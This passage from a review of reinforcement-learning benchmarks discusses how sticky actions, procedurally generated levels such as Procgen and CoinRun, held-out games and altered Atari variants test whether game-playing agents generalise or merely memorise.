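| Random no-ops: do nothing for a random time at the start | Replaying one sequence from the first frame | The rest of the game is still deterministic |
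| Human starts: begin from a point in a person's game | The same, and it tests the agent in more varied situations | The rest is still deterministic, and the choice of starting points affects the score |
| Random action noise: replace some actions with random ones | Relying on any long exact sequence | A good agent can lose a life through a move it didn't choose |
| Random frame skips: hold each action for a random time | Relying on exact timing | The agent can't react until the action ends, though each new action still takes effect at once |
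| Sticky actions | Relying on exact timing throughout the game | Some reactions come late, and the executed action is hidden |

No-ops, short for "no operations", imitate the delay of a human player at the title screen. The DQN work made them popular with a limit of 30, which allows only 31 different openings, each followed by a deterministic game. An agent could in principle memorise 31 sequences and use the first screen to choose among them. Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still do well, and that the effect of no-ops varies between games, with no difference in Freeway. Hausknecht and Stone did find a change in Freeway, perhaps because they allowed much longer waits.

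Human starts test an agent more broadly because they put it in situations it would not have reached by itself. But scores from different starting points are not comparable, since an agent that joins a game of Pong late can't reach 21 points, however well it plays.

Random action noise is the harshest method. In Q\*bert, a single random hop at the edge of the pyramid is fatal and the agent cannot prevent it, so a low score may reflect bad luck instead of bad play.

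Random frame skips are the method most similar to sticky actions. They change how long an action lasts but never delay its start, so the agent keeps perfect reaction time. They also make discounting irregular, because one decision may cover more frames than the next.

### Go-Explore

Go-Explore deliberately exploits determinism, then trains the agent not to depend on it. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) designed it for Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, where an agent may need hundreds of precise actions to earn its next points. Ordinary agents explore by adding random moves to their usual behavior, and those moves tend to kill them before they get back to the edge of the area they have explored.

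The first phase avoids this by saving the game. It keeps an archive of places it has reached, treating screens as the same place if they look alike when shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels. It picks a place from the archive, restores the emulator to the state saved there, and makes up to 100 random moves. If it finds a new place, or a better route to an old one, it stores the sequence of actions that led there. This phase uses no neural network.

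In Montezuma's Revenge, the best sequences averaged 57,439 points. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) later ran an improved version of the search on 55 games and found sequences that beat the human reference in every one. The search used the screen to identify new places, but the finished sequences could be replayed without seeing it. Even a superhuman score on a deterministic Atari game is therefore no evidence that the player responds to what is on the screen.

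The second phase uses these sequences to train a policy that responds to the game. It starts a neural network near the end of a stored sequence and trains it with random no-ops and sticky actions until it scores at least as well from there as the sequence did. It then moves the starting point slightly earlier and repeats this until the network can play from the beginning. The network doesn't have to copy the stored moves and may find better ones.

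Ecoffet and colleagues produced a working policy in only 40% of attempts when they had one stored sequence to learn from, but in all five attempts when they had ten. The resulting policies averaged 43,763 points in Montezuma's Revenge with randomness on, above the human expert average of 34,900, and completed the first level in 99.8% of tests.

Of the 57 search runs that completed the first level, 51 had a best sequence that exploited a bug that lets the player stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. Ecoffet and colleagues removed those sequences before the second phase, so the drop from 57,439 to 43,763 does not measure how much the first phase depended on determinism.

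In the 2020 work, scores often went up after the second phase.

| Game | Best sequence, fixed game | Trained policy, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 613,815 | 1,422,628 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall! | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 |

Scores rose in seven of the eleven games tested, fell in three and stayed at the maximum of 34 in Freeway. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the gains to finer tuning in the second phase and to having ten sequences to learn from. Gravitar's score may have fallen because its best sequence depended on exact timing, or because the policy was harder to train.

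Go-Explore also started an argument about fairness, because most of the agents it outscored had faced randomness during both training and testing, while Go-Explore had faced it only in the second phase. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that both conditions correspond to real problems, and they propose separate benchmarks for the two. An engineer who trains a robot in a simulator can save and reload the simulation freely, provided the finished robot copes with the real world, but a robot that learns in the real world can't return to a saved state this way.

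A later version of Go-Explore can handle randomness during training as well as testing, because it trains a policy to travel back to a chosen place instead of reloading the emulator. Given extra information, such as the character's position and room number, this version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall!. The original result therefore did not depend entirely on reloading the game.

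### What researchers use in 2026

Machado and colleagues recommended a standard set-up in which sticky actions are on, all 18 joystick inputs are available, and an episode ends only when the game is over, not when the player loses a life. Current software makes this set-up easy to use but does not enforce it. Among the environment names that most experimenters use, "ALE/Pong-v5" has a default stickiness of 0.25 and "PongNoFrameskip-v4" has none, so experimenters can turn sticky actions on or off by choosing a name, without ever discussing it.

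Papers from 2026 differ in whether they follow all three recommendations. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) does, as do Lintunen and Machado. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists up to 30 random no-ops but no sticky actions, and ends training episodes when the agent loses a life. Ecoffet and colleagues called no-op testing deprecated in 2020.

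Some papers use sticky actions in only some of their runs. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) does this, as does *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the setting differs even between runs of Pong. For the runs without sticky actions, the second paper notes that the opponent in Pong and the ball in Breakout are reactive. Reactivity does not remove the problem, because an opponent in a deterministic game reacts to the same moves in the same way every time.

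Fu and colleagues turned off sticky actions to remove randomness from their test of general-purpose models. This choice is easier to defend for such models than for a specialist network, because a model that hasn't practised a game for millions of frames has had little opportunity to find a fixed sequence of actions that wins.

Even the same stickiness can have different effects, so comparing two scores also requires knowing the frame skip and whether repeats are applied per frame or per decision. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) uses the standard stickiness of 0.25 but applies two frame skips of four, one on top of the other, so each decision lasts 16 frames. The average delay is still a third of a frame, but that is now 2% of a decision instead of 8%. Conversely, if separate software applies the repeats once per decision, then with a frame skip of four each repeat lasts four frames,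 and the average delay rises to one and a third frames.

These details can affect claims about milestones. Ecoffet and colleagues object that Agent57 set its record on the 57 games under easier and mostly deterministic conditions. They were presenting a rival result, but the conditions did differ.

### The objection from Procgen

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), who created Procgen, argue in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that sticky actions "only superficially address the underlying problem", which they see as Atari agents repeatedly meeting nearly identical states. A late action may put the character a few pixels from its usual position, but the room, the ladders and the enemies are the same. An agent could memorise a route through them and learn just enough to correct small errors.

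Go-Explore's trained policies complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge almost every time despite the noise, but the test uses the same rooms as training, so the result doesn't show how the policies would handle a changed layout, such as a moved ladder. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels, much as in Atari, the agents learned almost nothing that helped on other levels.

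The objection is stronger for some games than for others. In Pong, a paddle that arrives a frame late can hit the ball at a different point and change its angle, which may lead to a rally the agent has never played. In Montezuma's Revenge, the layout never changes, and a delay usually leaves the agent close to its familiar path.

Sticky actions also had a narrower purpose, which was to distinguish agents that respond to the screen from agents that replay a script. The Brute's collapse is good evidence that they do this. The test is still useful when a benchmark adds new levels. Procgen's games are deterministic from one step to the next, so an agent could still complete a level it has practised by replaying a memorised sequence.

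## Experiments that train on some levels and test on others

Sticky actions can disrupt a memorised sequence of moves, but the agent still plays the levels it practised. Researchers usually test whether its skill carries over to new levels by training it on a fixed set of level seeds, then measuring its score on other seeds without further training. All the levels follow the same rules, so an agent that has learned to play the game should score about as well on new levels as on old ones.

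### Mazes with arbitrary rewards

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used small grid mazes in which some objects add points and others subtract them. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, using three types of maze of increasing difficulty. Throughout training, a separate copy of the network played held-out mazes, but the agent did not learn from those plays.

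The best agents reached the maximum score on their training mazes in every condition, so training scores could not predict how they would do on new mazes. On new mazes, scores rose with the number of training mazes and fell with difficulty, and agents trained on only 10 mazes did badly at every difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how much an agent could memorise by making the rewards arbitrary. In the training mazes, the program flipped the sign of each object's reward with a set probability. Each maze's seed determined the flips, so its rewards stayed the same every time. When the probability is one half, an object's appearance doesn't show whether it is worth collecting, so an agent can score well only by recognising the maze and remembering which of its objects are good. Agents with small training sets came close to the maximum score. Agents trained on 10,000 mazes of the hardest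 type still scored better than random play.

Zhang and colleagues also used this set-up to test two remedies from Atari research, sticky actions and random starting positions. Agents trained with either or both could still memorise arbitrary rewards, and adding the same randomness to a test on familiar mazes did not reliably expose the memorising. Neither remedy changes the maze, so an agent that recognises it can still find the good objects from a new starting square or after an unwanted extra step. These agents only needed to recognise a place, unlike the Brute, which failed with sticky actions because it depended on exact histories.

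### Levels made by people

Levels from one generator may share features that other levels of the same game lack. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, therefore tested agents on both generated and human-designed levels. They used simple versions of Boulder Dash, Frogger, Solar Fox and the dungeons of The Legend of Zelda. Each game had five human-designed levels and a generator, written by the team, with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1.

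The table gives average scores in the Zelda game after 60 million steps of training.

| Training levels | New generated levels, hardest setting | Human-made level 1 | Human-made level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made level 1 only | 0.51 | 6.97 | −0.58 |
| Human-made levels 1 to 4 | 2.37 | 6.95 | 1.91 |
| Generated, always hardest | 3.56 | 2.40 | −0.62 |
| Generated, adjusted difficulty | 4.28 | 2.67 | 0.96 |
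| No training (random play) | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Maximum possible | 6.87 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The agent trained on a single level nearly mastered it but did worse than random play on level 5. Training on generated levels gave the best results on other generated levels. For level 5, however, training on four human-made levels worked better than training on generated ones, even though the generators could produce between 10⁸ and 10²⁴ different levels per game. Too few of the generated levels resembled the ones people had designed.

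The contrast was sharper in Frogger, where the best agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the five human-made ones. In Solar Fox, scores were similar on both kinds of level. How well an agent plays levels that its training generator didn't produce evidently depends on that generator as well as on the learning method.

In the "adjusted difficulty" condition, the generator started with the easiest levels, raised the difficulty by 0.01 after each win and lowered it by 0.01 after each loss. Agents learned to play Frogger this way, whereas agents that always faced the hardest levels learned nothing. In Boulder Dash, however, the agents stalled at a difficulty of about 0.2, so they never practised hard levels. On the hardest setting they averaged 4.86 points, compared with 8.32 for agents trained there from the start.

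### Sonic

In the same year, OpenAI released a benchmark made entirely of levels from commercial games. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) took 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games and held out 11 for testing. The held-out levels mostly contain objects and scenery from the training levels in new layouts.

The agent could practise on each test level for a million steps, about 18.5 hours of play, so the test was not zero-shot. Its result was its average score over the whole period, which meant that experience from other levels could help by giving the agent a better start or making it learn faster. Reaching the end of a level earned 9,000 points, with up to 1,000 more for speed.

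| Player | Test level only | After training on the other 47 levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 | 3,128 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 2,969 |
| Script search (JERK) | 1,904 | – |
| People | – | 7,438 |

The four human players had two hours to practise on the training levels, then one hour on each test level. Training on other levels doubled PPO's score but raised Rainbow's by only 8%, little more than the variation between runs. The agents' performance on test levels they had not practised hardly improved after the first few million steps of training.

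JERK is a simple program that never looks at the screen. It runs right, jumps at random, turns back when it gets stuck, and increasingly replays the action sequences that have worked best. Because the benchmark delays a quarter of actions by one frame, JERK averages each sequence's results over several attempts, which the Brute does not do. JERK outscored PPO trained from scratch. Adding randomness to the controls therefore doesn't always prevent a script from scoring well, especially in a game where running right usually helps and a late jump often does no harm.

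### CoinRun and the number of levels

Forty-seven levels are too few to show how many levels an agent needs to generalize. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, which generates levels from 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right while avoiding obstacles and enemies. The coin is the only reward.

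Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for 256 million steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. They used the three-layer image network from the DQN work and a deeper one from IMPALA, an earlier agent. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | DQN network: training | DQN network: new levels | IMPALA network: training | IMPALA network: new levels |
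|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, both networks solved nearly every training level but failed a third of the new ones. The agent with an unlimited supply of levels played about 2 million in the same number of steps. At that rate, an agent with 100 levels plays each around 20,000 times, and one with 16,000 levels plays each about 125 times. The deeper network needed fewer levels to close the gap between training and new levels. From 500 levels upwards it did better on new levels, even though its ability to fit more detail might be expected to make it memorise more.

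Cobbe and colleagues used sets of 500 levels to test several of supervised learning's standard remedies for memorising. They penalised large weights, randomly switched off parts of the network (dropout), covered random rectangles of the screen with colour (a form of data augmentation), and kept the network's internal signals on a standard scale (batch normalisation). All of these helped, but combining three of them was only slightly better than using the best one alone. Agents improved more on new levels when the program sometimes replaced their actions with random ones, or when training rewarded them for keeping their choices varied.

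That result seems to conflict with the maze study, where randomness did not stop agents from memorising. A likely reason is that the mazes with arbitrary rewards contained no general rule to learn, so memorising was the only way to score. In CoinRun, an agent can learn to jump over a saw wherever it appears, and randomness makes that skill more useful than a memorised route.

A small gap between training and test scores in CoinRun doesn't show what the agent is trying to reach. The coin is at the far right of every training and test level, so an agent can solve new levels by running right and ignoring the coin, as agents in later experiments did.

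### Procgen

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, which Cobbe and colleagues designed to combine the variety of Atari games with a supply of new levels. Several are modelled on arcade or home-computer games, including Chaser (Ms. Pac-Man), Leaper (Frogger) and Miner (Boulder Dash). Others include a maze, a space shooter and Heist, in which the player collects coloured keys to reach a gem. The generator varies the layout, the graphics, and where and when enemies appear. All the games use the same 15 actions and a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, so the same network design works for all of them.

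In the main experiment, PPO agents trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, for 200 million steps each. They overfitted to small sets in almost every game. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap, far more than the number of distinct layouts in a typical Atari game.

Repeating that experiment for every new method would take too much computing, since training a single agent takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommend training on 500 levels, close to the point where generalisation begins, and testing on the full range of levels. For the easy versions of the games, they recommend 200 levels and 25 million steps, which takes about three hours.

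To average over games with different scoring scales, they convert each score *R* to a normalised return:

*R*_norm = (*R* − *R*_min) / (*R*_max − *R*_min).

*R*_max is roughly the best achievable score. *R*_min comes from an agent trained with its observations blanked out, so a normalized score of 0 means no better than playing blind. In the easy versions of Maze and CoinRun, a blind agent still scores about 5 out of 10, which means it completes about half of the levels.

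In Zisselman and colleagues' tests, PPO solved 56% of unseen mazes, which is equivalent to a score of 5.6 and a normalised return of (5.6 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.12. In Heist, PPO succeeded 24% of the time, equivalent to a score of 2.4. Blind play earns 3.5 points in that game, so PPO's normalised return is −0.17.

Cobbe and colleagues also tested larger versions of the IMPALA network, with 2 and 4 times as many channels and therefore about 4 and 16 times as many weights. Larger networks learned faster and did better on unseen levels after training on 500. The small network from the DQN work, still a common choice for Atari, almost completely failed to learn. An agent can therefore fail on varied levels because its network is too small, even if the same network is adequate for one fixed game.

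### Why more levels can raise training scores

In supervised learning, a larger training set is usually harder to fit, so the training score falls. In many Procgen games, the training score fell at first but rose again once the set of training levels was large enough. The same pattern appeared in the earlier CoinRun work on CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant in which the player explores a large level to collect several coins.

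| Training levels | Average score in training | Average score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

An agent trained on 100 levels can memorise most of what it needs. With 1,600 levels, it practises each one less, so memorising works less well, but it hasn't yet learned to play reliably in general. With an unlimited supply of levels, it depends on general skill and scores higher than the agent trained on 100 levels.

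Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A large set contains levels of every difficulty, and the agent can learn on easy levels what it needs for hard ones. A small set may have no easy level that teaches a particular skill.

For each of eight Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues trained a PPO agent on a single difficult level. After 200 million steps, every agent still scored zero. Random moves almost never reach a reward on such a level, so the agent has no successes to learn from. The same algorithm makes progress in these games when it trains on many levels. Procedural generation can therefore make a game easier to learn as well as make the test more demanding.

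### A fixed sequence of levels

Many Atari games present their levels in a fixed order, and players reach later levels only by surviving the earlier ones. Cobbe and colleagues imitated this with the easy versions of the Procgen games. Every episode began on the same first level, the agent moved on when it completed a level, and any failure ended the episode. The sequence could continue indefinitely, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level.

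In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels, and their training scores rose. They scored much lower when tested on levels in a random order, which showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general.

Fixing the order of the levels also limits how many the agent sees, so the experiment changes two things at once. An agent that seldom passes level 20 trains on about 20 levels, and it plays the first few far more often than the rest. Agents overfit badly even when they train on 100 levels in random order. To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter would need to train another agent on the same 20 levels in random order.

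The combination is realistic for Atari, though. An agent learning Montezuma's Revenge also starts in the same room every time and reaches later rooms only if it survives. The comparison is weaker for Pong, which has no sequence of levels to memorise, and for agents trained with sticky actions, because Procgen's games are deterministic once a level begins. The result shows that a rising score in a fixed sequence can come entirely from learning those levels, but it doesn't show how much of any Atari agent's score comes from learning specific levels.

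### Frame stacking on generated levels

Procgen agents normally receive one image at a time. Cobbe and colleagues compared this with a stack of four images and with a recurrent network, and found that all three performed similarly overall. Stacking made a noticeable difference in only a few games. The recurrent network did better in Jumper, where the player searches a large level for a carrot, but it was unstable in Leaper and Ninja.

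The similarity reflects the design of the games, which Cobbe and colleagues built to need little or no memory so that poor memory would not be mistaken for poor generalisation. The screen often displays what the player would otherwise have to remember. Heist shows the keys the player holds, Jumper has a compass pointing to the carrot, and Plunder shows the time remaining and the type of ship to attack. In Maze, only the player moves. Motion in other games is often slow or predictable. For example, the enemies in Dodgeball move slowly, and FruitBot always scrolls in the same direction.

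A single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Training on more levels doesn't help with that, because the missing information changes from moment to moment within a game. Cobbe and colleagues used a stack of four frames when they ran their PPO agent on Atari.

CoinRun shows that motion can matter on generated levels too. In the original version, the colours of two small squares in the corner of the screen encoded the player's horizontal and vertical speed. When Cobbe and colleagues replaced the squares with a frame stack or a recurrent network, agents still learned but did worse on new levels. The agent had to learn to work out its speed from several images, and that skill also had to generalise. The Procgen version has no such squares, which its designers say makes it significantly harder.

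Six Procgen games also have variants that require memory, according to the designers. In the variants of Dodgeball, Heist, Maze and Miner, the agent sees only a small patch around itself. The standard versions of CaveFlyer and Jumper already show only part of the level, and their variants keep the dead ends that the generator normally removes. All six variants also have larger worlds, so they and the standard games are not matched pairs like those in POPGym Arcade. An agent might score lower on a variant because it forgets where it has been or because it has further to go.

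An experiment from the CoinRun work suggests that agents with memory need many more training levels to generalise. In RandomMazes, the agent sees a patch of 9 by 9 cells and uses a recurrent network. With 1,000 training mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 16,000, it solved 99% and 87%, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. In CoinRun, the same image network without the recurrent part almost closed the gap with 8,000 levels. The games differ in other ways, but the result fits Zisselman and colleagues' finding that a recurrent agent can use its memory to recognise training mazes.

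### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the suite, usually in the form that needs less compute. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* trains on easy levels 0 to 199 of each game and tests on levels 200 onwards, so the two sets don't overlap.

The main ways of narrowing the gap between training and test performance follow from the early experiments. Larger networks help, and so does altering the training images so that the agent can't rely on irrelevant details. Some methods choose which levels the agent practises, as Justesen and colleagues did by raising the difficulty during training. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies this idea inside a learned model of the game. The model learns from a million recorded steps per game across 200 levels, and the agent practises in it before facing unseen levels.

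Another approach uses separate networks for choosing actions and for estimating future return. Suppose two levels begin with similar screens and have the same best first move, but one offers twice the future return because it contains twice as many rewards. To estimate return accurately, a network has to tell the levels apart, perhaps by their backgrounds. If the same network also chooses actions, its choices may come to depend on the background too. With separate networks, the one that chooses actions doesn't have to tell the levels apart to estimate return.

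Maze and Heist have been the hardest games for generalisation. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) notes that, until recently, methods did only slightly better than a random walk in them. ExpGen, which explores when its networks disagree, reached normalised returns of 0.66 in Maze and 0.60 in Heist. These scores are much higher than PPO's, but ExpGen still fails to solve roughly one level in five.

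*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* trains agents to imitate demonstrations, using 20 from each of 200 levels. Some demonstrators could see the whole task, while others had part of the information hidden from them. Agents that imitated the "blindfolded" demonstrators did better on unseen levels. Players who can see the whole maze walk straight to the cheese, so their imitators learn a route, whereas blindfolded players have to search, which also works in mazes the imitator has never seen. This result fits the epistemic argument that an agent on a new level needs to know how to gather information.

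The methods are hard to rank overall because researchers test them on different games. Some use all 16 games, while others use only Maze and Heist, or a handful chosen because earlier methods did badly on them. The agents may also learn in different ways, by playing, from recorded games or from demonstrations. A score of 8 in Maze is therefore not equivalent across these training methods, even when the number of training levels is the same.

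*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) criticises the generalisation gap on three grounds: the rule for choosing actions, the randomness left in a trained policy, and the lack of a baseline for random play. A tester can pick actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, or always take the most probable one. Both rules may work equally well on a familiar level, but on an unfamiliar level the second can make the agent repeat a mistake for ever. Two laboratories using different rules could therefore measure different gaps for the same trained network.

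Another concern is that researchers designed Procgen's games themselves, which Bellemare and colleagues had avoided by choosing Atari. Cobbe and colleagues set the difficulty of Procgen's games so that their baseline agents would make good progress in 200 million steps, and their standard algorithm was PPO. PPO did well more consistently than Rainbow in their comparison, though Rainbow was clearly better in several games. Setting the difficulty this way may have contributed to PPO's advantage.

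### Holding out whole games

New levels from the same generator can show whether an agent has overfit to its training levels, but researchers can also overfit a method to a benchmark by tuning its settings, such as the learning rate. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that an algorithm's performance often depends mostly on these settings and not on its mathematical properties. For example, a new method, SimPLe, appeared to beat Rainbow on a test that allows only a short period of Atari play. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow properly for the same test, and it proved significantly stronger.

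Bellemare and colleagues split the Atari games into a tuning set and an evaluation set. This guards against tuning that overfits to the evaluation games, but the agent still learns each of those games from scratch.

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) holds out games to test the agent itself. It uses ten Game Boy games from five series, including Pokémon and The Legend of Zelda. In each series, the agent can explore one game without limit, but it gets no rewards, demonstrations or instructions. The researchers then test it on that game and on a second one that it was not allowed to train on. Each game has 50 short tasks, such as opening a door or winning a fight, and the agent sees only the screen and acts only by pressing buttons.

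The agents are general-purpose models that read images and text. Without training on the games, Gemini-3.6-Flash did best, completing 49.3% of the tasks. The other commercial models tested, GPT-5-Mini and Claude-4.5-Haiku, are also cheaper versions in their families, so the results don't show what the strongest models can do.

Attempts to improve a model through its own play mostly failed. In one method, Gemma-4-31B set itself tasks in the training games, judged whether it had succeeded, and learned from the attempts it judged successful. Its overall success rate fell from 40.7% to 22.6%. The drop was larger in the test-only games, which Ashok and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Success fell from 38.8% to 8.2% in Pokémon Red, the training game, and from 36% to 4% in the held-out Pokémon Crystal. Overfitting can explain only a small part of the decline, because the model also got much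 worse at the game it had practised. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the model misjudged its own attempts.

A gentler method worked better. A separate program searched each training game for unfamiliar screens, and the model wrote a guide based on what the program found. In Sword of Hope 2, a game used only for testing, the success rate rose from 66% to 72%. Success fell in other games, so the overall rate rose by less than one percentage point, to 41.5%.

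It is also harder to hold out a game from a general-purpose model, because its training data may describe the game. GPT-5 can explain how to get past the guards outside a city in Pokémon Red, which a new player has to discover. To reduce this problem, Ashok and colleagues added two fan-made Pokémon games with little documentation. Models that could recall nearly every step needed to finish the official games could recall less than 30% of the steps for the fan-made ones.

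An agent based on Gemini-3.6-Flash played Pokémon Red and the fan-made Pokémon Brown. In Red, it tried from the first screen to trigger the scene that leads to the player's first Pokémon, and it soon obtained one. In Brown, the player has to walk to the next town to get one, and the agent never left the starting town. The games differ in layout as well as familiarity, so this pair alone can't show how much prior knowledge mattered. The same pattern appeared in a second pair, Pokémon Crystal and Pokémon Prism, which makes prior knowledge a more convincing explanation.

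### Benchmarks as stand-ins for other problems

Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that every paper about a learning algorithm makes a claim about generalisation, even if it never mentions the subject. Most readers care about Atari scores only as evidence of whether the method will work on their own problem. Vinitsky calls that problem, which the paper's author doesn't know, the "hidden challenge problem".

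Generalisation by a trained agent is different from generalisation by the algorithm that trained it. An agent that plays unseen Procgen levels well has a skill that extends to those levels, but this provides little evidence about whether the same algorithm would also train a good robot controller. Testing the algorithm on held-out games provides somewhat more evidence, although these are still video games.

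Vinitsky uses this to explain why researchers still rely on variants of PPO after about ten years. Newer algorithms have better reported results on benchmarks, but the field has no agreed way to turn those results into a ranking people trust. PPO seems safer because it has succeeded in games, robotics and language models. Progress was easier to trust in computer vision because the main benchmark consisted of photographs that resembled the images people wanted to classify.

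PPO and Rainbow ranked differently in Sonic depending on whether the agents had first trained on other levels, and in Procgen depending on the game. Readers therefore can't use these results to choose between the two for a new problem.

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to distinguish between solving a simulator and using it as a proxy for learning elsewhere. The distinction affects which methods are fair and underlies the dispute over whether Go-Explore should be allowed to reload saved positions.

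As a remedy, Vinitsky proposes testing algorithms on a very large number of benchmarks and keeping the changes that improve on the previous best under an agreed ranking rule. Faster simulators make this more practical, but they favour algorithms that spend most of their time playing the game over those that spend it updating the network. Even 50 training runs may not be enough to show a difference between two algorithms, and the benchmarks may still have little in common with the problem a reader wants to solve.

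## Experiments that alter a game after training, with human players for comparison

Researchers can change a game itself after training, rather than only testing the agent on unseen levels with the same rules. For example, they can speed up the traffic in Freeway or remove the monkeys from Kangaroo, then measure the agent's score without further training. Some of these changes are meant to make the game easier. An agent that has learned to play should score at least as well on an easier version, and researchers can check whether a version is easier by having people play it too.

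### Two ways to change a closed game

Atari cartridges hold compiled code that is hard to read, so an experimenter can't easily edit a game's rules. The older solution is to use the console's switches, which select a game's mode and difficulty. Machado and colleagues made these settings available to learning agents in the release that introduced sticky actions. A mode can change how objects look, how fast they move or whether the player can see them.

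Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, proposed using these mode and difficulty settings to test generalisation. The settings, like the games, were made by commercial designers rather than by experimenters with a method to test. However, there are few of them. Farebrother and colleagues count 414 combinations across the 48 games that have more than one, which is fewer than nine per game on average.

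The other way is to overwrite the console's working memory during play. For example, one byte might hold a car's horizontal position. On every frame, the game's code reads that byte, moves the car and stores the new position. If the experimenter's program resets the byte to the same value after each frame, the car stands still, although the code on the cartridge hasn't changed. HackAtari, a software package from the Technical University of Darmstadt, collects changes of this kind so that other researchers can switch them on by name.

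Overwriting a game's working memory can change only what the game stores there. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) explain that HackAtari mostly cancels things that would otherwise happen. It can stop the monkeys in Kangaroo from appearing, but it can't move the ladders, because the game doesn't store their positions in working memory. *JAXtari* instead rewrites the games from scratch in a modern programming language, which makes every rule editable.

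### DQN on the console's own variations

Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default version of four games for 50 million frames, with sticky actions. They then tested it on nine other versions without further training. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on each of the nine. The table gives average scores over five training runs.

| Game | Change from the default version | Trained on the default | Trained on the variation |
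|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Some cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway | More and faster vehicles, including buses | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway | The same, and a collision sends the player back to the start | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| HERO | The game starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |
| HERO | The game starts at a still later level | 33.9 | 326.1 |
| Breakout | Bricks are invisible until the ball hits them | 43.4 | 67.6 |
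| Space Invaders | The shields move from side to side | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders | The same, with a wider ship that is easier to hit | 140.4 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders | Aliens are invisible until the player hits them | 179.0 | 518.0 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a point for each crossing. The agent averaged 31.4 points on the default version, but its average fell to 15.8 when some cars could change speed. An agent trained with those cars scored 29.9, so the variation itself is barely harder than the default.

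With the buses and faster traffic, the agent almost never crossed. Farebrother and colleagues report that always repeating the single best action scores 5.0 points on this version, much more than the agent scored after 50 million frames of practice on the default road. They point out that going up while avoiding cars works on every version, and that DQN doesn't seem to have learned to do it.

To find out when the damage occurs, they tested copies of the network saved every 500,000 frames. On the versions with faster traffic, scores rose early in training and then fell while the agent kept improving on the default road, which is the classic pattern of overfitting. On the version where cars change speed, the score levelled off without falling, and the other games showed no clear rise and fall.

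In HERO, the player explores a series of mazes to rescue trapped miners. An agent trained on the default game could reach level 3 and sometimes level 4. The first variation starts at level 5, which adds few new elements, yet the agent scored almost nothing there. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised routes, which sticky actions don't prevent. This test is more like the Procgen experiments than the Freeway ones, because the agent faces new levels with mostly familiar rules.

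Two of the variations hide information. In Breakout, agents trained with invisible bricks scored 67.6, close to the 72.5 that agents reached on the ordinary game. Hiding the bricks evidently lowers a practised agent's score only slightly, although the runs varied widely. The default-trained agent's lower score of 43.4 with invisible bricks therefore has more to do with an unfamiliar screen than with missing information. In Space Invaders, agents trained with invisible aliens scored 518.0, below the 698.8 that agents reached on the ordinary game, so hiding the aliens appears to make the game harder. But the default-trained agent scored only 179.0 with invisible aliens, so most of its loss must come from something other than the missing information.

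### Regularisation and further training

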